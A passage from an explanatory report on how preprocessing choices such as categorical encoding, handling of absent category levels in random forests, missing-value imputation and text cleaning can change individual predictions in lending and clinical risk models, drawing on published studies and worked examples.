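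Gertheiss and Tutz focused mainly on the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and can set some of them to exactly zero. A zero coefficient merges a category with the reference. In the late-payment example, a lasso penalty of 30 with A as the reference predicts 4.25 for both A and B, and 6.5 for C. With C as the reference, it predicts 3.5 for A and 5.75 for both B and C. The squared error is again the same, but the choice of reference determines whether people in B get the same prediction as people in A or people in C.

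The problem still affects applied work. *R2VF* (Ben Dror, 2025), a paper on a method developed in the insurance industry, gives the example of predicting income from ten cities. The analyst follows a common-sense convention and picks the largest city as the reference, but that city also has the highest income. The lasso can merge other cities only with the reference, which raises their predicted incomes.

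The encoding can also depend on software defaults. Scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder* keeps every column by default, and its documentation warns that dropping a category "breaks the symmetry of the original representation" and can bias penalised models. The option "first" drops the first category in the tool's list. In the documentation's example, this makes "Female" the reference because it comes before "Male" alphabetically. Statisticians have worked on penalties that do not depend on the coding, as in *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018) and *Fitted value shrinkage* (2023).

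*Efficient Representations for High-Cardinality Categorical Variables in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that many encodings are linear transformations of one another and should in theory give the same results, but finds that results can differ considerably in practice. Regularization penalties can produce such differences even in linear models. The theoretical equivalence does not cover decision trees, because they are not linear models.

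### Which groups a tree can form

A tree that handles categories directly can split jobs into any two groups. With k categories there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits, or seven for four jobs. With integer codes, the tree can only split the jobs at one point in their numerical order, which leaves three possible splits. In the table of 800 borrowers, clerks and nurses defaulted less often than drivers and welders. Alphabetical coding assigns clerks 0, drivers 1, nurses 2 and welders 3, so no single split separates the two lower-risk jobs from the two higher-risk ones.

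One-hot encoding instead lets each split separate only one job from all the others. Target encoding sorts the jobs by default rate, so one cut can put drivers and welders together, but the order depends on the smoothing strength, m. With m = 100, welders come between clerks and drivers, so one cut can group them with clerks and nurses. With m = 10, welders come after drivers, so any single cut that separates clerks from drivers leaves welders on the drivers' side.

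Further splits do not always make up for such a restriction. Wright and König simulated a task where the outcome depended on how many of four digits were odd. With 100 training records and 16 outcome classes, forests using the digits as ordinary integers misclassified a median of 83% of cases, compared with 3% for forests that first sorted the digits by their relation to the outcome. They designed this task to be hard for integer codes, and the differences were generally smaller with only two classes. On survival data from Australian AIDS patients, all the methods had about the same accuracy. Data like these are more relevant to arbitrary differences between individuals, because accuracy gives no reason to prefer one encoding.

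A developer may not know which kind of split a model uses. The automated tool H2O converts categories to integers internally by default for its tree methods. According to its documentation page *categorical_encoding*, H2O splits on the order of these integers when a setting allows too few bins for each category to have its own.

### Categories a split has never seen

Trees that avoid encoding have their own problem, which Au (2017) called "absent levels" in *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors*. A level is one value of a categorical variable. Training determines where a split sends the levels present in its part of the training data, but the software must also send later cases with other levels somewhere.

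A level can be absent because no past borrower had that job, because the random sample for one tree left out everyone who did, or because earlier splits sent everyone with that job down another branch. The last cause makes the problem common even for familiar categories. In a simulation by Wright and König with ten categories, on average only two or three remained at a depth of ten splits or more.

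Au studied the original random forest code by Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler and the R package randomForest. For numerical outcomes, the software sorted the levels by their average outcome and cut the sorted list, so the left branch always had the lower predictions. It recorded an average of zero for absent levels. If all outcomes were positive, as with prices, absent levels went left, towards low predictions, because zero was below every cut. If the analyst subtracted a constant large enough to make every price negative, absent levels went right, towards high predictions, even though the goods were the same.

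For yes-or-no outcomes, the package used a similar method when a variable had more than ten levels, sorting them by the share of cases in class 1. Suppose the four jobs stand for such a longer list, and a branch contains nurses, clerks and drivers but no welders. If class 1 means default, the shares are 2% for nurses, 5% for clerks and 10% for drivers. A cut between clerks and drivers puts nurses and clerks on the left, and welders go with them because their recorded share is zero. If class 1 means repayment, the shares are 90% for drivers, 95% for clerks and 98% for nurses. The same division now puts drivers on the left with welders, so renaming the two classes has moved welders from the low-risk group to the high-risk group.

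With fewer levels, the software tried every possible division, and the order of the levels could determine the result. It stored each division as a whole number whose binary digits show which levels go left. For example, if clerk, driver, nurse and welder are numbered 1 to 4, the number 1 (binary 0001) sends only clerks left, and the number 3 (binary 0011) sends clerks and drivers left. In a branch whose training data contains no drivers, these two divisions fit equally well, and both may be the best because they separate clerks from nurses and welders. The search runs upwards from 1 and accepts a new division only if it is strictly better, so it keeps the first, and a driver who arrives later goes right with nurses and welders. If the order of the jobs is reversed, the same rule sends the driver right with clerks.

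Au compared seven ways of handling absent levels. The first two follow the existing software, one always sending the case left and the other always sending it right. Four come from research on missing data: stop at the split and predict from the cases there, follow the branch with more training cases, pick a branch at random in proportion to its size, or follow both branches and weight the results. The seventh avoids the problem by one-hot encoding the variables before training.

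He ran each example with 1,000 seeds and predicted each case using only trees that had not trained on it. Within a run, the first six rules used the same forest, so the seed could not explain differences between them, but one-hot encoding required a new forest. The percentages below compare average performance with the best of the four missing-data rules.

| Data | Cases | Median share of trees affected | Always left | Always right | One-hot |
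|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 159 | 4.3% | 6.2% worse | did well by coincidence | 2.2% worse |
| Vote in the US House | 424 | 8.8% | 1.5% worse | good on one measure | good on one measure |
| Type of bridge | 72 | 56.4% | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 4.5% worse |

The measures are root mean squared error for car prices, AUC for the vote, and a penalty on confident mistakes for bridges. On a second measure for the vote, which gives more weight to finding the "Yes" votes, always going left was 3.7% worse. Following both branches did best for car prices, and the random and majority rules did best on the other two datasets.

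These average losses are small, but the effect on particular cases could be much larger. The House vote was on a 2016 bill about Puerto Rico's debt, and one of the four predictors was the member's state. Seven members were their state's only representative. A tree trained without one of them had no data on that state, so the problem affected over 96% of the trees that predicted their votes. Always going left gave significantly higher probabilities of a "Yes" vote than the other rules, and always going right gave lower ones. The differences grew with the share of trees affected. After allowing for chance agreement, Au found that both fixed directions often disagreed with every other rule on the predicted vote.

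Au recommended that software adopt the random rule as a provisional measure and that users choose one-hot encoding in the meantime, even though one-hot encoding can reduce accuracy. The random rule removes a systematic bias but adds some variation between reruns for people in rare categories. Averaging over many trees should keep that variation small.

### What current software does

Some of this behaviour has persisted. Smith, Biggs and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Forest*, report that the R packages randomForest and ranger give absent levels the highest rank, so they always go down the right-hand branch. Combined with target encoding, this biases predictions towards the first class, the opposite of the direction Au described for yes-or-no outcomes. Swapping the arbitrary class labels can therefore still change a case's classification.

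The details vary between packages. Smith and colleagues' later paper, *Out of (the) bag*, found that randomForest cannot process a level missing from the whole training set if the variable is supplied as an unordered category, but can if the variable is supplied as plain text. It then numbers the values alphabetically within whatever data it receives. Clerks may be 1 and drivers 2 in the training data, but if this week's applicants are all drivers and nurses, drivers may get 1, the code for clerks. Dana's score would then depend on who else applied that week. Python's scikit-learn requires numerical input for its forests and treats absent levels as missing values. If the training data had no missing values, it sends absent levels down the branch with more cases, the majority rule in Au's comparison.

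For regression, *randomForest* began centring the outcomes on their average in version 4.6-9, so absent levels no longer always go left when all prices are positive. Au points out that this does not address the underlying problem. The CRAN manual for the current release, *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression* (Breiman, Cutler and colleagues, 2024; version 4.7-1.2, September 2024), still describes a split as an integer whose binary digits send each level left or right. This format has no third option for a level that was absent from the data used to choose the split.

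Smith and colleagues also tested other ways of handling absent levels, using bacterial genomes to trace Campylobacter infections to their source. Absent levels are frequent in such data because many gene variants occur in only one or a few samples. Giving absent levels the highest rank caused systematic bias. Assuming that an absent level is equally likely to belong to any class removed the bias. Their other method, which placed each new variant near the known variants it most resembled, was also unbiased and at least as accurate as the target-based approach. It needs outside information about similarity, which exists for genes and could exist for jobs, but not for every variable.

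### Evidence on groups and on individuals

The most direct evidence of how encoding affects people is about groups rather than individuals. In *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) compared one-hot encoding ethnicity, target encoding it, and leaving it out. Using COMPAS data, they trained logistic regression, a neural network and boosted trees to predict whether the COMPAS software had rated a defendant as medium or high risk. A second dataset gave similar results. They also weakened the target encoding by varying amounts, either by smoothing it or by adding random noise to the encoded values during training.

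Including ethnicity improved the AUC but widened the differences between ethnic groups by up to a factor of ten. Target encoding without smoothing or noise gave about the same results as one-hot encoding. With the strongest noise, its results often matched those of the models that left ethnicity out. For logistic regression, a noise level of about 0.3 brought the group differences close to their minimum and lowered the overall AUC only slightly. Smoothing had a negligible effect on the boosted trees. Mougan and colleagues conclude that one-hot encoding discriminates more than target encoding, but their results suggest that much of target encoding's benefit comes from the noise, which partly hides ethnicity from the model.

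The noise reduced the AUC sharply for Asian and Native American defendants, who each made up less than 1% of the data, but only slightly for African-American defendants, who made up 44%. Mougan and colleagues also combined ethnicity with marital status to form 46 categories. The largest gap between these groups in the share of medium- and high-risk cases that the model correctly identified was 0.16, compared with 0.015 for ethnicity alone and 0.08 for marital status alone. All three figures come from models that did not include the attributes, so dividing people into smaller groups was enough to reveal a larger gap.

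Group results such as overall accuracy do not show how many people received a different prediction, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Studies that count those people seem to be very rare. Recent comparisons of encoders mostly report overall scores, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the encoding, retrained the model, and counted the individual decisions that changed beyond rerun variation. The size of the effect in real lending or hiring data is therefore unknown. The ridge example proves that the effect can occur, and Au's experiments show that the treatment of rare categories can change classifications.

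In the closest recent work, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and changed how they represented age and race when explaining its predictions. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction into contributions from each variable. In American census data on income and health insurance, grouping ages into ranges could move age by as many as 20 places in the ranking of a person's most important variables. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in one category could reduce the measured importance of race to almost zero. In one case from the income data, age fell from first place to fifth while the prediction stayed negative. A lender could therefore refuse the same applicant under both representations but give a different main reason.

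## Filling in missing values

Unlike encoding, imputation supplies a value that the applicant did not give, so it relies on assumptions about why the value is missing. Incomes are "missing completely at random" if the gaps are unrelated to anything about the borrowers, as when a scanner fault wipes some of the forms. They are "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on what the lender has recorded, such as occupation. Drivers might leave the field blank more often than clerks, as long as income makes no difference among people in the same job. Incomes are "missing not at random" if, for example, low earners are more reluctant to state their income than other people in the same job.

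The lender can check whether drivers leave the income field blank more often than other applicants, but without the missing incomes it cannot check whether low-paid drivers do so more often than better-paid ones. Most imputation methods estimate Dana's income from the incomes other people reported, so if low earners tend to leave the field blank, the estimates will tend to be too high.

### From column means to chained equations

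Mean imputation ignores the rest of Dana's record. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the past borrowers most similar to Dana in the fields she filled in, and averages their incomes. If the five nearest earn 20, 22, 24, 26 and 33 thousand, her missing income is filled in as 25 thousand. The result depends on the number of neighbours and on how the columns are scaled, since scaling changes which borrowers count as near.

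Imputation by chained equations is designed for tables with gaps in several columns. Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Fill every gap with a value drawn at random from those observed.
2. Take one column with gaps and fit a regression that predicts it from the other columns. Replace its filled values with random draws from the fitted model.
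3. Do the same for each of the other columns with gaps, using the latest filled values.
4. Repeat the whole cycle several times.

The draws are random because the regression does not determine Dana's income exactly. It might predict about 26 thousand, give or take 6 thousand, so one run could fill in 22 thousand and the next 31 thousand. With single imputation, the developer runs the procedure once and treats the filled-in values as if they had been recorded. With multiple imputation, the developer runs it K times and gets K completed tables that differ only in the filled-in values.

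The developer then fits a model to each table and has to combine the results. One option is to score Dana with every model and average the scores. Another is to average the models' coefficients into a single model, following Rubin's rules. *The estimation and use of predictions for the assessment of model performance* notes that predictions can be constructed from these parts in numerous ways, so multiple imputation adds another preprocessing choice.

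### Two routes to a different score

Like other preprocessing choices, imputation can change Dana's score through her own record or through the fitted model. A small example separates the two.

Suppose a lender predicts late payments from income alone, using a straight line fitted by least squares. Four past borrowers earned 20, 20, 30 and 50 thousand and made 7, 7, 5 and 1 late payments. A fifth made 10 late payments and left the income field blank. The mean of the reported incomes is 30 thousand and the median is 25 thousand. If the lender fills the blank with the mean, the fitted line is 12 − 0.2 × income, with income in thousands. If the lender uses the median, the line is about 12.5 − 0.226 × income.

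| Applicant | Line fitted with the mean | Line fitted with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reported income of 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Reported income of 50 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Dana, gap filled with 30 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Dana, gap filled with 25 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

Reading down Dana's two rows shows that her own gap adds about one late payment to her prediction. Reading across shows that the fifth borrower's gap lowers the prediction for the applicant who earns 50 thousand by 0.7, although that applicant's record is complete, and hardly affects the one who earns 20 thousand. If the lender refuses anyone with a prediction above 6.5, the choice between mean and median decides Dana's application, and almost all of the difference comes from her own gap. In a real dataset with thousands of rows, one borrower's gap would matter far less, but half the rows might have gaps.

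### Repeating the imputation on 1,747 patients

Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede (2020), in *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome*, measured both effects in medical data. Their first dataset covers 1,053 heart patients in Leiden who received cardiac resynchronisation therapy, of whom 153 died within two years. Half of the records had gaps, nearly all in one heart measurement. The measuring device had failed, so these values were plausibly missing completely at random. The second dataset covers 694 leukaemia patients who had a stem cell transplant, of whom 184 died within a year. About a third of those records had gaps, mostly in three variables, and no equipment failure explained them.

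Mertens and colleagues imputed the missing values by chained equations and predicted each patient's risk of death with logistic regression. They used tenfold cross-validation: they divided the patients into ten groups, or folds, and predicted the outcomes of each group with a model fitted to the other nine. They then repeated the entire analysis ten times with new imputations.

To summarise how much the predictions varied, they averaged each patient's predicted risk over the ten replicates and recorded how far each replicate deviated from that average. Their measure, R, is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of these deviations, in percentage points. They left out patients whose average risk was below 20% or above 80%, because predictions near 0% or 100% have less room to vary. R therefore excludes low-risk patients, and there must have been many of them in the cardiac data.

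With a single imputation, R (the width of the band containing the middle 80% of deviations) in the cardiac data was 20.6 percentage points for patients with missing values and 9.9 for those with complete records. For a patient with missing values, one replicate might therefore put the risk at 30% and another at 50%. In the leukaemia data, R was 15.3 points for patients with missing values and 9.6 for those with complete records.

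The table shows what happened in the cardiac data with more imputations.

| Imputations | Predictions averaged: gaps | Predictions averaged: complete | Coefficients averaged: gaps | Coefficients averaged: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 9.9 | 20.6 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

Mertens and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed with the number of imputations. They measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. In the cardiac data, accuracy improved slightly between one imputation and ten but no further after that, and in the leukaemia data it was essentially constant. It also did not differ between the two ways of combining models. A developer who compared only Brier scores would have had almost no reason to prefer 1,000 imputations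 to one, although individual risks were far more stable with 1,000.

In theory, the spread of an average of K independent quantities is inversely proportional to the square root of K, and the values in the two columns for averaged predictions fall at close to this rate. Dividing 9.9 by the square roots of 10, 100 and 1,000 gives 3.1, 1.0 and 0.3, almost exactly the observed values. For patients with missing values, the same calculation gives 6.5, 2.1 and 0.7, slightly below the observed values.

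All of this variation came from repeating one imputation method with new random draws, so it is a form of rerun variation and does not show the effect of switching methods. Mean imputation involves no random draws and would have produced none of this variation, but that stability would not make the filled values more likely to be correct.

### Why averaging the coefficients stalled

Averaging coefficients stopped helping at an R of about 6.5, and Mertens and colleagues do not identify a cause. The imputations are an unlikely cause, because for a fixed set of training patients, the average of 1,000 sets of coefficients should be nearly the same whichever 1,000 imputations the developer draws.

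The division into folds fits this description. When Mertens and colleagues averaged predictions, they drew a new division for every imputation, so a patient's final risk was an average over up to 1,000 imputations and as many divisions. When they averaged coefficients, they kept one division for the whole analysis. If each replicate started from a new division, the model that scored a given patient was fitted to a different set of patients in each replicate, however many imputations were used. This would also explain why R stopped falling at about the same level for complete records (6.9) as for records with gaps (6.5). If imputation were still the main source of variation, predictions for the records with gaps should have varied more.

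On this reading, part of the variation under single imputation also came from the folds. If R is treated like a standard deviation, so that the squares of independent sources add up, the imputation effect for complete records is about 7 points instead of 9.9 (9.9² − 6.9² ≈ 7.1²). For patients with missing values, it falls only from 20.6 to about 19.5. Single imputation therefore still makes individual risks unstable, but the disadvantage of averaging coefficients is probably exaggerated. A hospital that fits its final model once to all its patients would not have the variation that comes from folds.

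*Calibration of prediction rules for life-time outcomes* (Mertens, 2021), a follow-up study of the same two groups of patients, modelled survival times instead of death within a fixed period. It used the same arrangement of folds and found the same pattern. With averaged coefficients, R stayed well above 4.5 points even for complete records, while averaging predictions over 1,000 imputations brought it below 1 point.

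Mertens and colleagues recommend phasing out single imputation for prediction, averaging predictions instead of coefficients, and using far more imputations than the 5 to 10 that an earlier review had found in most clinical applications. Practice has only partly followed these recommendations. For example, *Development and Internal Validation of a Multivariable Prognostic Model for Sustained Remission*, a 2026 study of depression in older adults, used 30 imputations but still averaged the coefficients.

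### Filled tables as neighbouring datasets

In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh and colleagues study how the choice of imputation method affects disagreement among equally good models. Two imputation methods produce training tables that differ only in the rows that had missing values. Ganesh and colleagues call two tables of equal size k-neighbouring if they differ in exactly k rows, an idea they take from privacy research.

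Their theorem concerns tables that differ in a single row. Call the two versions of that row z₁ and z₂ and the tables D₁ and D₂. Let ℓ(h, z) be 1 if model h misclassifies row z and 0 if it does not. All the other rows are the same, so the difference between the model's error rates on the two tables is

error(h, D₁) − error(h, D₂) = (ℓ(h, z₁) − ℓ(h, z₂)) / n

The main assumption is that z₁ is the harder version, meaning that no good model gets z₁ right and z₂ wrong. A good model's error on D₁ is then at least as high as its error on D₂, so every model that meets a given error limit on D₁ also meets it on D₂. The Rashomon set for D₁ is therefore a subset of the one for D₂, and its ambiguity cannot be higher.

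Suppose the lender accepts any model that makes at most two mistakes on ten past borrowers, and one model makes two mistakes on the nine whose records are complete. The tenth borrower defaulted, but his income is missing. If the developer fills in an income that makes him look like a typical defaulter, the model classifies him correctly and stays in the set of accepted models. If the developer fills in an income that makes him look like someone who repays, the model makes a third mistake and drops out of the set.

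By the theorem, D₁ also has more overlap than D₂ between the two classes, defaulters and borrowers who repaid. This result assumes that the classes are equal in size and that the best possible classifier for D₁ does at least as badly on z₁ as the best possible classifier for D₂ does on z₂. Greater overlap therefore goes with less disagreement, whereas earlier research found more disagreement on harder tasks. The results differ because Ganesh and colleagues hold the error limit fixed, while earlier work compared separate tasks and set a limit for each.

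The main assumption can fail when both versions of the row lie near the decision boundary, where good models may differ on which is harder. It also becomes less realistic as more rows differ, because the proof requires the same ordering in every one. For the general case, Ganesh and colleagues offer only a conjecture, which they test by experiment.

The researchers used American census data on income and a dataset of bank customers. After setting aside a test set, they deleted a random share of the values in the training data and filled the gaps with the mean, the median, the most common value, the average of the five nearest neighbours, or chained equations. They trained 100 models for each filled table and kept those within a common error limit, chosen so that at least 50 remained. They repeated the procedure ten times. Tables with more overlap between the classes tended to produce less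 ambiguity.

They also designed two imputation methods to control disagreement. Both start with a model trained on the mean-filled table. For each row with gaps, they try all five standard fills and record the model's confidence in its prediction for each. MultLow keeps the fill with the lowest confidence, which makes the row harder to classify, and MultHigh keeps the one with the highest. As the theory suggests, MultLow consistently gave some of the lowest ambiguity and MultHigh some of the highest, at similar accuracy. The difference grew as more values were missing.

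The shift from 14% to 24% mentioned earlier comes from using these steered methods on the income data. It shows how far a developer could deliberately increase ambiguity, and two standard methods may well differ less. Ganesh and colleagues deleted values only from the training data, so the result reflects changes in the fitted models, not gaps in the records of the people being scored. They also deleted the values at random, so the result doesn't cover the harder case in which low earners withhold their incomes.

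These percentages measure disagreement among models trained on the same filled table, not how many people's decisions change when the developer switches imputation methods. Ambiguity could rise from 14% to 24% while the one model the lender uses makes the same decisions as before. Two filled tables could also both have an ambiguity of 14% even though models trained on one refuse many people whom models trained on the other would accept. Ganesh and colleagues write that the choice of imputation method affects up to 10% of the population. More exactly, at least 10% of people get conflicting predictions from the models trained on one table but not from those trained on the other. It is unknown how many of them would get a different decision.

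### Whether some imputations are better justified

A developer might reply that the choice of imputation method differs from the order of job codes because some methods reproduce the missing data better than others. A developer who uses a good method therefore has a reason for the resulting score. This argument has solid support for at least some purposes.

*Predicting missing values. A good idea?* (Van Buuren, 2026) compares two ways of filling in a missing value from the rest of the record. Predictive imputation uses the value a regression predicts. Stochastic imputation adds random noise to that prediction, with the same variance as the regression's errors. Van Buuren simulated data with known properties, deleted half the values of one variable, y, filled them in both ways and averaged the results over 200 samples of 1,000 cases. The table gives the results when the other variables predicted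 y only weakly and values were deleted completely at random.

| Property of the completed data | True value | Predictive | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of y | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share of cases above the true 90th percentile | 10% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation of y with another variable | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared error of the filled values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

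Predictive imputation makes the data too uniform because it gives everyone with the same recorded characteristics the same value. It also strengthens the apparent relationship between variables, since the filled values lie exactly on the regression line. Adding random noise to the predictions corrects both problems but doubles the average squared error. The true value and the filled value then each differ from the prediction by an independent random error of equal variance, and the two variances add.

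Popular software showed the same contrast. MissForest, which predicts missing values with random forests, had biases like those of predictive imputation. The mice package, which uses chained equations, gave results close to the true values throughout, apart from small errors in the share of high values. SoftImpute was less predictable, and in the weakly related data it made the filled values far too spread out. Van Buuren concludes that squared error is a poor measure of imputation quality, although it remains a dominant criterion in machine learning.

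This is a good reason to prefer stochastic imputation for estimating averages, spreads and relationships in a population. But a lender wants a score for one person, and for that purpose the doubled error is a drawback. If the software fills in Dana's income with one random draw, the lender's decision about her may depend on that draw. The lender can avoid this by averaging over many draws.

Filling in a single estimated income can also mislead, because the risk at the average income can differ from the average risk. Suppose Dana is equally likely to earn 20 or 32 thousand, and the model gives a default risk of 14% at 20, 8% at 26 and 6% at 32. Her average risk is 10%, so a lender that refuses applicants at 10% or above turns her down. If the lender instead fills the gap with her average income of 26, the model gives 8% and she gets the loan. If the lender wants her expected risk given what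 it knows, averaging the risks is better justified.

A crude fill can be good enough for prediction, depending on the value used. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) examines a fixed rule, such as filling with the mean, followed by a learning method that can fit any pattern given unlimited data. Predictions at a filled value are the best possible only if that value reveals that the original was missing. Suppose 100 past drivers reported an income of 26 thousand and 5% defaulted, while another 100 left the field blank and 15% defaulted. If the developer fills the blanks with 26 thousand, the model cannot distinguish the two groups and predicts 10% for everyone in them. A driver who truthfully reports 26 thousand is then refused because of how the developer filled other people's gaps. Adding a column that marks the gaps lets the model separate the groups. If the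 model is flexible enough, filling the gaps with a value that nobody reports, such as −1, also works.

*Imputation for prediction* (2024) likewise notes that better imputations generally improve predictions from linear models, but may matter less when the model is flexible, the data include indicators for missing values, or few values are missing. Several imputation methods are likely to be about equally accurate under these conditions, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing among them. For a categorical variable, treating "missing" as its own category is often the most effective approach.

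The reply therefore rules out some options but leaves more than one. Evidence can exclude a single random draw for Dana, or a median with no marker for missing values when people who leave blanks default more often. It usually does not show whether the developer should use five neighbours or ten, or whether drivers with blank fields earn less than drivers who reported an income.

### A gap at the time of decision

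The methods described so far apply mainly to a finished table. When Dana applies, the lender has to fill in her missing income using the information available that day, which is a problem for chained equations. Statisticians normally include the outcome when they impute the training data, because leaving it out weakens the relationship between the filled variable and the outcome. The software can therefore estimate a past borrower's income partly from whether they repaid, but it can't do this for Dana because nobody yet knows whether she will repay.

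Mertens describes a way round this, in which the developer adds the new record to the old data, marks its outcome as missing too, and imputes everything together. The developer then fits the models to the past cases and uses them to score the new one. The imputation and model fitting have to be repeated for each new case or batch. If the lender processes a week's applicants together, the other applicants' records can also affect the value imputed for Dana. Storing the imputation equations and applying them to each new record would be simpler, but Mertens found that standard software did not allow this. Another option, which Mertens and colleagues attribute to Mercaldo and Blume, is to fit a separate model for each pattern of missing values, so that a model without income scores everyone who left income blank.

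Deployed risk calculators often fill in missing values with a simpler rule than their developers used in training. English doctors use the QRISK family of models to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and patients with a risk of 10% or more are eligible for statins. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, reproduced QRISK's methods with the records of 3.8 million patients. They developed their models with 20 imputations but scored patients as the QRISK calculator does, replacing missing measurements such as cholesterol with the mean for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity.

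Among women whose risk was 9–10% under a model with the same variables as QRISK2, the most elaborate alternative model gave the middle 95% risks between 4.4% and 16.3%. That model filled in missing values with randomly imputed values instead of means, but it also added risk factors, regional differences and a trend over time. The time trend contributed most, so the range does not measure the effect of imputation alone.

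Some missing values are filled in by convention. When testing QRISK3, *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* followed the approach already used for the algorithm, counting patients with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers, those with no recorded ethnicity as white, and those with no record of a condition such as diabetes as not having it. It replaced missing deprivation scores with the median. A convention like this gives the same answer every time, but a smoker whose doctor never recorded their smoking gets a lower predicted risk than an identical patient with a complete record.

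Mühlemann and colleagues studied a case in which the same inputs are missing for everyone. They used the records of 359 women in Bern and SCORE2, a European calculator of cardiovascular risk, and hid each woman's blood pressure and cholesterol in turn. They compared five ways of estimating the risk SCORE2 would have given her with all her inputs. Three gave a single number, based on column means, on averaged risks from multiple imputation, or on the values expected given the woman's other characteristics. Two gave a distribution of possible risks, and these scored better, partly because the scoring method treated a single number as a completely certain forecast.

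A distribution of plausible values also shows whether the missing value could change the decision. If a woman stays below the threshold at every plausible blood pressure, her doctor doesn't need the measurement. If some plausible values would put her above it, the doctor can measure her blood pressure before deciding. England's guidelines recommend collecting real values rather than relying on the calculator's means. Similarly, a lender whose decision depends on Dana's missing income could ask her what she earns.

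## Turning text into features and records into prompts

When Dana leaves her income blank, the developer has to supply a value. Text already contains the information, so the developer instead decides how much of it reaches the model. The developer can convert the text into columns of numbers for a conventional model, or write out the whole record as text for a language model.

### One note under the classical steps

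Suppose a loan officer phones Dana and two other applicants and writes a sentence about each:

- Dana: "She is not missing payments but is working nights."
- Elif: "She is missing payments but is working nights."
- Rosa: "She is missing payments but is not working nights."

Featurisation starts with tokenising, which means splitting the text into words or parts of words. The developer may then put everything in lower case and delete stop words, which are very common words such as "she", "is", "but" and "not". Stemming cuts off endings, so "missing" becomes "miss" and "payments" becomes "payment". Lemmatising uses the dictionary form instead, so "is" becomes "be". Finally, the software gives each remaining word its own column and counts how often it occurs.

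| Features | Dana | Elif | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stems, stop words deleted | miss, payment, work, night | miss, payment, work, night | miss, payment, work, night |
| Stems, "not" kept | miss, payment, work, night, not | miss, payment, work, night | miss, payment, work, night, not |
| Word pairs containing "not" | "is not", "not missing" | none | "is not", "not working" |

Deleting stop words gives the three applicants identical features. Keeping "not" separates Elif from the other two, but Dana and Rosa still have the same features because word counts ignore order. Counting pairs of neighbouring words separates all three if the developer forms the pairs before deleting stop words.

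Deleting "not" can change whether an applicant gets a loan. Suppose 60 past borrowers had notes saying they were missing payments, and 24 of them (40%) defaulted. Another 40 had notes saying they were not missing payments, and 2 of them (5%) defaulted. If the developer deletes "not" and the borrowers are otherwise alike, the model predicts the average for all 100, 26%. A lender that refuses anyone at 10% or more then turns Dana down. With a column for "not missing", the model can predict 5% for her, and she gets the loan.

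Small differences in wording can also change what stop-word removal deletes. Some tokenisers split "isn't" into "is" and "n't". If the list of stop words includes "not" but omits "n't", the filter deletes the negation from an officer's note that says "is not missing payments" but keeps it in one that says "isn't missing payments".

Embeddings replace each word with a list of numbers, so "salary" and "wages" can have similar features. The simplest way to represent a note is to average the lists for its words. This again ignores order, so Dana and Rosa get the same average. A language model that processes the whole sentence at once can give them different embeddings.

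From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud, and referred the top 10% for investigation. The model's 315 input variables included caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as comments on physical appearance (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, found that a comment about low self-esteem could count as grounds for suspicion, although a caseworker might see it as a sign of vulnerability.

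### What studies of text cleaning measured

Older research generally found that these cleaning steps make little difference. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2017), in *On the Role of Text Preprocessing in Neural Network Architectures*, trained two kinds of neural network on nine collections of news, medical texts and reviews. They compared plain tokenising with lowercasing, lemmatising and joining multiword names such as "United States" into one token. Plain tokenising performed about as well as the best option on eight of the nine collections.

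The exception was the medical collection, where one network's accuracy was 30.8% with plain tokenising, 37.5% with lowercasing and 29.0% with multiword names joined. Averaged over the nine collections, the gap between the best and worst option for that network was 2.4 percentage points. The gaps were smallest in the collections with the most training data.

Mascio, Kraljevic and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Text Classification Approaches in Electronic Health Records*, studied a task in which negation is central: deciding whether a hospital note affirmed that a patient had a disease, or mentioned the disease only to rule it out or raise it as a possibility. The best model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.5% with lowercasing alone and 94.1% with punctuation removal and stemming added. Mascio and colleagues conclude that cleaning has a minor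 impact. Most of their results support this, but removing punctuation lowered the score of one of the weaker models by 3.4 points.

Both studies report only overall performance. One of Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar's networks classified 88.9% of film reviews correctly, both with plain tokenising and with multiword names joined. Two classifiers with that accuracy could agree on every review or disagree on up to 22.2% of them, by the limit derived earlier. Neither study gives results for deleting stop words, the step that made Dana's note identical to Elif's. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar leave it to future work, and Mascio and colleagues list it in their methods but don't include it in their reported comparisons.

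### Embeddings from two Wikipedia snapshots

Developers often download word embeddings that someone else has trained on a large body of text, and the publisher may later release a version trained on newer text. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (Leszczynski, May and colleagues, 2020) is an early study that measured how many individual predictions such an update would change.

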